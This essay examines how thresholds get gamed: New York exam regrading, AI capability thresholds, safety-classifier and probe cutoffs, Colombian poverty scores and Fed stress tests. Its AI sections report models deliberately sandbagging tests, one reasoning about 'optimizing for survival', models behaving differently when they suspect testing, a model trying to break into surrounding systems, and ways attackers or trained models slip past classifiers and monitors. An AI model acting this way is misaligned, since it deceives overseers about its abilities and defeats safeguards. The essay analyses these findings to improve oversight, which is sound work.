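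These cases became public because the companies announced them. Outsiders cannot see how many models came close to a threshold and were judged to be below it despite doubts, and there are too few models to study whether results bunch just below the threshold. School exams provide far more data on what graders do when they care about the result.

High school students in New York need to pass the state's Regents exams to graduate. Until 2011, teachers graded the exams of students at their own school and had some discretion on essay questions. The state even told schools to regrade mathematics and science papers that fell just short of 65, the main pass mark. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff, 2019) examined the results in New York City and found far too few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them. It estimates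 that between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading these papers, and most of the excess disappeared. The rest disappeared after the city had teachers from other schools do the grading. The students and the pass marks were much the same, so the excess must have come from the graders.

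Money and career pressure do not seem to explain why teachers manipulated scores, since the manipulation was just as common where schools and teachers had little to gain from better results. The researchers think that most teachers wanted to help students who had narrowly failed. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses, apparently because some stronger students moved on without learning the basics.

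AI companies have a stronger interest in their test results than teachers had in the Regents exams they graded, and more discretion in judging them. Staff who have worked on a model for a year may also judge a borderline result leniently without meaning to deceive anyone. The comparison is limited because companies publish some of their results and outside experts repeat some of the tests, whereas normally nobody outside the school saw a Regents paper.

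The New York reforms worked by having teachers from other schools grade the papers and by removing the second look at papers near the line. OpenAI has taken a step towards the first change. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. However, the New York teachers decided the grade, while OpenAI's leaders make the final decision under its 2025 framework. The strength of OpenAI's own testing staff is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

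### Models that score low on purpose

An outside grader doesn't help if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an early demonstration in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a set of multiplication problems and the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics. Before answering, the models came across documents stating that a score above 50% would trigger a procedure to remove their arithmetic skills. The researchers compared their scores with those in a version where doing well was in the model's interest.

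| Model | Score when doing well was in its interest | Score when more than 50% meant losing the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |

All three models scored lower when a score above 50% would have made them lose the skill being tested, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from above that threshold to below it. On average, o1 still scored above 50% and would have lost the skill anyway, while Claude 3 Opus was already below the threshold and had no need to score lower.

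The setup was very artificial. The researchers wrote the documents, placed them where the models would find them, and gave the models a goal that would be harder to achieve if their arithmetic ability were removed. The experiment shows that these models could link a score to its consequences and act accordingly, but it gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored lower when the researchers gave it no goal, apparently because it was trying to stay useful to its users.

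*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports further tests by Apollo and OpenAI. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model read that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% in chemistry, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should fail some questions to avoid exceeding 50%. This is much closer to a trader staying just below a tax threshold. The researchers had not given the model a goal that conflicted with a high score, though they had still invented the documents it read.

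The researchers also trained o3 to read and apply rules against deception. Across a wide range of tests, its rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that such awareness made covert behaviour less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

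Apollo found similar behaviour when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. OpenAI reports that the model sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions even without an explicit goal, and that in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. High scores in these subjects trigger safeguards. The model's overall rate of covert behaviour was low, and the sandbagging did not change the outcome because OpenAI applied the High biology safeguards anyway. The wording of a model's reasoning is also uncertain evidence of motive, since a model trained on many stories about self-preserving machines may reproduce their language without any lasting wish to survive.

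#### Finding the hidden ability

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether investigators could catch a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged on certain tests. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models.

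The second team could not reliably identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Some sandbaggers imitated a weaker model so well that their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. Methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising but did not work consistently. Briefly training a model on the test task worked best, and a single correct example was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. However, training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

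The researchers built the underperformance into these models, so the study provides no evidence about motive. It tests detection, and underperformance that a model developed on its own could be easier or harder to detect. But a company doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging to apply a capability threshold. It can train the model on the task and use the higher score. OpenAI's framework adopts a similar principle, requiring testers to either overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. For instance, if a model scores 42% against a threshold of 50% and could plausibly be hiding ten points, the company should treat it as above the threshold.

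#### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one test of its behaviour. According to Help Net Security's report on the release, Anthropic also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

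A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It may try harder, and many tests are so contrived that any careful reader would recognise them. Such suspicion matters more for tests of good behaviour than for tests of ability. OpenAI relied partly on a behaviour test when it judged Astra safe enough to release. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks along with tempting chances to break into the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in during 56% of these tests and that Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, or it may be better at recognising a trap, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

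To sandbag a test of ability, a model that suspects it is being tested must also know or guess that a high score has consequences, prefer to avoid them, and give believable wrong answers. The experiments show that models can do each of these three things when researchers arrange the circumstances. None shows a model escaping a real company's safeguards this way, although successful sandbagging would leave little trace.

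### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold that would depend less on test questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed measuring such limits with perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

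A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 half the time and 1/16 the other half. Its loss is the average of ln 4 and ln 16, which is ln 8, so its perplexity is 8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a developer would stay within the limit by keeping perplexity above a stated value.

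Perplexity has some advantages over the thresholds in use. Unlike training compute, it reflects better algorithms, because a model that learns more from each operation predicts text better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a commenter from METR made this point in favour of the proposal but was unsure whether perplexity is the right measure for a limit. Perplexity is also a single number that requires no judgement about what counts as meaningful help. Developers measure it before the training that teaches the model to pursue goals, so the model probably has less opportunity to sandbag.

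Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied by publishing his company's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

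A company could game the limit without falsifying anything. It could stop the first stage of training just before its model reached the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity does not measure. It could also leave out training material that resembles the test text. The model would then predict that text worse but still be just as good at, for example, finding software flaws.

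In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared models that anyone can download on an index that combines many ability tests. Among models whose raw versions had the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

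If the figure holds for the leading companies, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because the companies in his data were free to improve both stages of training, whereas companies under a limit would have a strong incentive to move money and researchers to the stage that the limit does not cover.

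## Cutoffs on classifiers and on monitors of a model's internal activity

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters to block help with weapons. In filters like these, a classifier scores how harmful each conversation looks, and the system blocks the answer if the score passes a cutoff. A company may judge a model against a capability threshold only a few times, but a classifier's cutoff applies to every message, so a user who is blocked can try again a minute later.

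### How a score becomes a decision

A text classifier is usually a language model that reads a conversation and judges it. An activation probe is much smaller and doesn't read the words at all. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which hold what the model has worked out so far. The probe takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest kind, the score is

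s = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of their weights. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and σ converts it to a score, s, between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The system blocks the answer if s is greater than a cutoff, τ.

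A probe adds almost no computation, because the main model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations.

Lowering the cutoff catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured this trade-off for "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their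 best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tried caught 55%.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, far more than in ordinary use. If the real share is one in 1,000, a million conversations contain 1,000 high-stakes ones. The probe would flag 430 of these and 9,990 others, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. Some of its mistakes come from single words. It flagged a user who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone if a false positive directly affected the user.

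### Where developers put the cutoff

Google has added probes to the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which tested whether probes could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave each kind of error a weight and chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted total. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted 50, missing an attack counted 5, and flagging a harmless security question counted 2. With these weights, a lower cutoff that wrongly flags one more ordinary prompt in 100 is worthwhile only if it catches more than ten extra attacks in 100.

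They then tested the classifiers on new prompts.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | Google's selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
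| Attacks that develop over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on reworded attacks, and the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

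Long prompts were the main design problem. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for a large codebase, and a probe that averages over all of them fails because nearly all the text is harmless. The probe Google selected averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. But taking a maximum gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm as prompts get longer. One design that relied on the single highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

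For their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many attacks it missed, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against their best probe. Google's task was probably harder, because a request to attack a computer system can look very much like a request to defend one.

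### A cheap probe that decides what a stronger classifier sees

Running a language model as a classifier on every message is expensive. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computing scores every message and passes only those above a first cutoff to a stronger classifier. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the first classifier is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The second is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those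 the probe had passed on. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses some extra computing time but doesn't affect the user.

Google's researchers tested a cascade with two cutoffs on the probe's score. The system allows messages that score below the lower cutoff, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade can make fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

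Anthropic compared four designs by paying people to look for jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
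| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. With automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks for the third design that worked across the questions. The researchers compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of that improvement probably comes from different cutoffs and traffic.

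The probe's cutoff limits the share of harmful messages that the whole cascade can catch, because the stronger classifier checks only the messages that the probe flags. If the probe flags 95% of harmful messages and the stronger classifier catches 99% of those, the cascade catches 94%. Even a perfect second classifier would raise this only to 95%. Lowering the probe's cutoff so that it flags 99% of harmful messages would raise the total to 98%, but the stronger classifier would also have to check more harmless messages.

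Developers therefore set the first cutoff low. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage only checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, a broader test than looking for attacks. Anthropic's third design passed on about 10% of traffic, but its small first classifier still used 77% of the system's compute because it processed all the traffic. Replacing that classifier with a probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth.

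McKenzie and colleagues instead sent a stronger model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the middle of the ranking. With 40% of cases sent to the stronger model, this cascade performed as well as that model did alone on all of them. Choosing cases from the middle suits a test in which half the conversations are high-stakes. In real traffic, where harmful messages are rare, the middle of the ranking would consist almost entirely of harmless ones, so the cascade would need to send cases nearer the top.

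### Fifty attempts at the same cutoff

Suppose each harmful request has a 2% chance of scoring below the cutoff, slightly higher than the rate in Anthropic's test of its best probe. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts then has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Now suppose the company closes an account at its third flag. Each blocked attempt counts as a flag, so the person has to succeed before the third block. The chance that the first three attempts all fail is 0.98³, or about 94%, which leaves a 6% chance of success.

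Honest users also accumulate flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 messages gets one false flag on average and has about an 8% chance of getting at least three.

| The account closes at | Harmful user succeeds within 50 attempts | Honest user loses the account within 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| The first flag | 2% | 63% |
| The third flag | 6% | 8% |
| The fifth flag | 10% | 0.4% |
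| The tenth flag | 18% | Less than one in a million |
| Never | 64% | Never |

In this example, waiting for the fifth flag instead of the third protects about 95% of the honest users who would have lost their accounts, and raises the harmful user's chance by only about four percentage points. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% also helps, because closing accounts at the third flag would then affect about 1.4% of the example's honest users.

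Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each refusal will do better than 2% on later attempts, while someone who keeps sending nearly the same request will do worse, because the classifier will probably give each version nearly the same score. At the extreme, if 2% of attackers had an approach that always works and the rest had nothing that works, an attacker would be no more likely to succeed with fifty attempts than with one.

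False flags also cluster on certain people. At the Google probe's 6.7% error rate on harmless security questions, someone who asks 50 of them would have about a two-in-three chance of collecting at least three flags, even if the errors were independent. Closing accounts automatically would therefore hurt many people who defend computer systems. A company can avoid some of this harm by having a person read the flagged conversations before it closes an account.

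Attackers can also automate their attempts. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's paid programme could together. A well-funded attacker could presumably build something similar, so it matters how many attempts the company allows before it responds.

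### Adding up what one account does

Reviewing a whole account is a form of aggregation, just as banks must add up a customer's cash deposits for the day. The company has to decide what period to cover. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 10,000 messages will get about ten false flags, so a lifetime limit of three flags would eventually close almost every busy account. A monthly limit would be fairer, but a patient attacker could spread attempts over several months.

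The company also has to decide which accounts belong together. Someone who opens a new account after each closure gets three more attempts each time, and with 17 accounts the chance of success is back to about 64%. The limit works only if accounts are hard to open or the company can tell that one person is behind several. Linking accounts by payment card, for instance, would catch some repeat offenders but also join the accounts of a family that shares a card. If a business uses one account to serve thousands of customers, one customer's flags could close the account for everyone.

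Counting flags also misses messages that score below the cutoff. Users can reword a request or divide a task so that every score stays low, much as depositors split cash to avoid a bank report. A bank's daily total works because it includes deposits below $10,000. An equivalent safeguard for an AI system would combine evidence from messages that are not suspicious enough to flag on their own.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is working on something harmful, and such users send a certain kind of message three times as often as honest users do. One such message raises the odds that the user is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which is too low to justify any action. If each message is independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the user about six times as likely to be harmful as honest.

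Messages are rarely independent evidence, though. A biology student may send ten similar questions because they all come from one assignment, and the ten together provide little more evidence about the student than the first alone. A system that didn't account for this would wrongly flag many students. Combining scores also requires the company to keep and re-examine conversations that gave it no reason for suspicion, so users lose some privacy.

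Classifiers already combine evidence within a single conversation, but this is harder than judging one message. Google's selected probe missed a much larger share of the attacks that developed over a conversation than of the short ones.

An AI company could study how its users respond to a cutoff, because it can store every score. Users don't normally see their scores, so they can't aim for a point just below the cutoff, and messages are unlikely to cluster sharply there. A more telling pattern would be a user who keeps returning to one subject, in messages that score lower and lower, until the system answers.

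### Training a model against its own monitor

Developers can also use probes to watch for misconduct by the model itself, such as deception. A developer with a probe for deception might be tempted to use it in training as well, by subtracting the probe's score from the reward the model receives:

total = reward − λ·s,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Training then favours any change that raises this total. The model may stop deceiving people (a real response), or its activations may shift so that the probe gives a low score while the deception continues (a reporting response). The simplest probes depend on a single weighted sum of thousands of activations, so a small shift could be enough.

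Before this kind of training, a low score is some evidence that the model is honest. Afterwards it is much weaker evidence, because training would have lowered the score whether or not the model was honest. A developer can check the model's honesty with a second monitor that was kept out of training, just as researchers compared the incomes that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported. This works only as long as the developer doesn't use the second monitor to train or choose the model. If the developer trains several versions and releases the one that scores lowest on the second monitor, that score starts to become weaker evidence too.

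### The training method called circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that changes a model's internal activity to make the model unable to produce harmful answers. The method, called circuit breakers, shares its name with the trading halts in stock markets, but it has no trigger level. It operates only during training, so nothing compares a score with a cutoff when people use the model.

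The method uses a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its activations with those of the model they are training.

- On harmful answers, training penalises the new activations for pointing in the same direction as the original ones. If x is the original list and y the new one, the penalty is the larger of 0 and cos(x, y), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
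- On ordinary conversations, training penalises any distance between the new activations and the original ones, so that the model keeps its abilities.

Training starts with nearly all the weight on the penalty for harmful answers and ends with the two penalties weighted equally. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations change so that the answer breaks off or turns into nonsense. The researchers hoped this method would work against attacks they had not seen, because it targets the harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

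In the first tests, run with and without various attacks, the method reduced the average share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. The method requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

A month later, Schwinn (2024) tested the models against a stronger attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The attack succeeded every time, and Schwinn concluded that the original claims may have been too optimistic, although the result might not carry over to ordinary misuse. In 2026, Kramár and colleagues worked on monitors because they still considered training methods in general too weak to make a model reliably reject harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues also chose classifiers with cutoffs.

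Removing the cutoff also has drawbacks. A company that finds its classifier is refusing too many chemistry students can change the cutoff the same day, but with circuit breakers it would have to retrain the model. Circuit breakers also produce no flags, so the company can't add them up across an account.

### How far Anthropic relies on its internal monitors

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that it was focusing on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder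 to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic already runs monitors that read internal activity, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He is referring to attempts to find out what a model is thinking, which is harder than recognising a user's request for help with a weapon. The probe in Anthropic's cascade has a narrower task and a stronger classifier behind it.

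Some newer monitors build on tools that translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a set of activations and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, so a useful description has to carry information about them, but training does not directly reward the description for being true. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had an unstated belief that it was being tested, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

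A description is easier to understand than a score, but Anthropic still has to decide how worrying it must be before someone investigates. If the monitor only gives early warnings, a false alarm just wastes an investigator's time, so Anthropic can act on weak signs. If the monitor were the main defence, Anthropic would also have to use it to decide when to stop the model, and each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

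## Thresholds that are secret, random or moving

Spanish companies aim just below a published revenue threshold, but chatbot users can't do the same with a classifier's hidden cutoff. Officials could make other thresholds harder to aim for by keeping the formula for the measured quantity secret, checking people at random or letting the threshold move.

### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households in poorer neighbourhoods and giving each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. A computer program from the central government calculated the score from about 24 answers on housing, utilities, education, income and family make-up. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

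The government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet sometime after July 1997. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, used the records of about 18 million people in urban areas to estimate how much the percentage of people at each score drops just above 47. In every year from 1994 to 1997, the drop was less than 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.87 points in 1998, 1.21 in 1999 and 1.68 in 2001. These drops are large because, on average, only about 1% of people have any given score.

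Most of the scores matched when the researchers recalculated them from the recorded answers. Whoever lowered the scores had therefore mostly done so by changing the answers, which is much easier for someone who knows the formula. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

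A recession in 1999 could also have lowered scores, but it would not have produced a sharp drop at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no drop at 47. The drop was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. This suggests some mayors traded low scores for votes.

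The timing suggests that the formula was the cause, but public knowledge was also changing. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and some municipalities held more interviews before elections. As people learned they needed a low score, mayors had more to gain by supplying one. The study has no group of municipalities that never received the formula, so it can't fully separate the two causes.

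Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, a third of the number who should have qualified. In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret. Individuals manipulated the new system too, according to a 2008 study they cite. A family can guess without the formula that it should report fewer possessions, so secrecy probably does more to stop officials from producing thousands of precise scores than to stop households from lying.

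### Why the Fed kept its models secret

Until 2018, the Federal Reserve gave only broad descriptions of the models behind its bank stress tests. In 2019, it began to release more information about certain equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) quotes the reason Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, gave in 2016 for keeping the full stress-test models secret. He said that banks that knew the models could choose assets with low estimated losses and take their risks where the models were weak. Nvidia did something similar when it kept the memory speed of its chips, which export limits did not measure.

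In Leitner and Williams's own analysis, a bank knows better than the regulator how an investment would do in a crisis, but it also wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the bank knows that the regulator's model will pass an investment, it goes ahead even when its own staff expect heavy losses. If the model is secret, the bank invests only when

q·G ≥ (1 − q)·c,

where q is its chance of passing, G is its gain if it passes and c is the cost of failing. Dangerous investments are more likely to fail, so the bank now has a reason to use what it knows.

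Take a bank that would gain $40 million from an investment that passes and lose $60 million if it fails.

| Secret test | Investment | Chance of passing | Bank's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Dangerous | 30% | –$30 million |
| Hard | Sound | 55% | –$5 million |
| Easier | Dangerous | 45% | –$15 million |
| Easier | Sound | 75% | +$15 million |

The hard test leads the bank to avoid the sound investment as well as the dangerous one, while the easier test deters only the dangerous one. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the difficulty freely, a secret test is always better than a fully public one.

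The proof has limits. When very different banks must meet the same pass mark, full disclosure can be better than secrecy. Partial disclosure is sometimes better than either, especially for banks with a strong appetite for risk. For example, the regulator could name the assets that its model rates very highly, which would make banks warier of other assets. The proof also covers only one test, but real banks take the test repeatedly and can learn from earlier results.

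### A capital requirement that varies with the result

Until 2020 the Fed could object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks if the test showed that they would leave it with too little capital. A slightly higher loss estimate could therefore block payments worth billions of dollars. The Fed then replaced this pass-or-fail decision with the stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that each bank must hold on top of a 4.5% minimum. As a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, the buffer is

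the larger of 2.5% and (R₀ − R₁ + d),

where R₀ is the bank's capital ratio at the start of the test, R₁ is the lowest ratio it reaches, and d is a year of planned dividends.

A bank whose capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the Fed's stress test, and which plans dividends of 0.5%, has a buffer of 4%. If the Fed's loss estimate rises by 0.1 percentage points, the buffer rises to 4.1%. A bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets would then need another $500 million of capital, but it would not face a sudden ban.

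The change removed the notch, so banks no longer had a particular result to aim for. But it also gave every bank above the 2.5% floor, including those that used to pass easily, a reason to reduce its estimated losses. These banks would still benefit from knowing the models.

### Fair notice and the published models

Banks complained that even careful preparation could not protect them from an unexpected and expensive result. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed, blaming its opaque models for volatile capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). They argue that a bank that must raise another $500 million should be able to work out why, plan for it and challenge mistakes.

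In a paper for the Boston Fed, Guynn argues that the Fed should disclose everything about its tests unless secrecy prevents a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a financial panic, or encourages firms to share confidential information. Gaming would rarely meet that standard, because it weakens a test gradually.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions for public comment. It also proposed to consult the public on each year's recession scenarios and on any major change to the models before making it. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes the Fed's Michelle Bowman, who regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

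In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected the comments. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), arguing that public comment would make the tests stagnate and that the freeze was already keeping banks' requirements out of date. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020, but the result did not change any bank's buffer.

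The Fed adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). From 2028 it will also base each buffer on the average of a bank's two latest tests (Levy Economics Institute, *Smoothing the Stress Test*, 2026). The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on their overall level, while Barr, who cast the vote against, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). One drawback of averaging is that if a bank's result worsens from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year.

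In early December 2026 it was too soon to know whether banks would game the published models, because no buffer yet depended on them. One sign of gaming would be banks buying more of the assets for which the Fed's models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. The Fed could respond by changing the models, but it would have to publish major changes first.

### Audits of the lowest reports

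Tax authorities can also audit people at random. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde compared random audits with a cutoff rule in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985). Under the cutoff rule, the authority announces that it will audit only people who report less than a stated income. Anyone who earns more can report exactly that amount without being audited, so reports cluster there.

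Reinganum and Wilde found that, with fixed taxes and fines, a cutoff rule does at least as well as random audits, even though the pile at the cutoff looks like a failure. An example with a proportional tax shows why. A town has 100 taxpayers, 25 at each of four incomes: €20,000, €40,000, €60,000 and €80,000. The tax rate is 30%, and anyone the authority catches pays the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. Taxpayers care only about what they expect to gain or lose.

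| Audit policy | Chance of audit | Expected gain from evading €1,000 of tax | Tax and fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random audits | 20% | €400 | €900,000 |
| 20 audits among reports below €50,000 | 40% below €50,000, none from there up | –€200 below €50,000, €1,000 above it | €1.2 million |
| 34 random audits | 34% | –€20 | €1.5 million |

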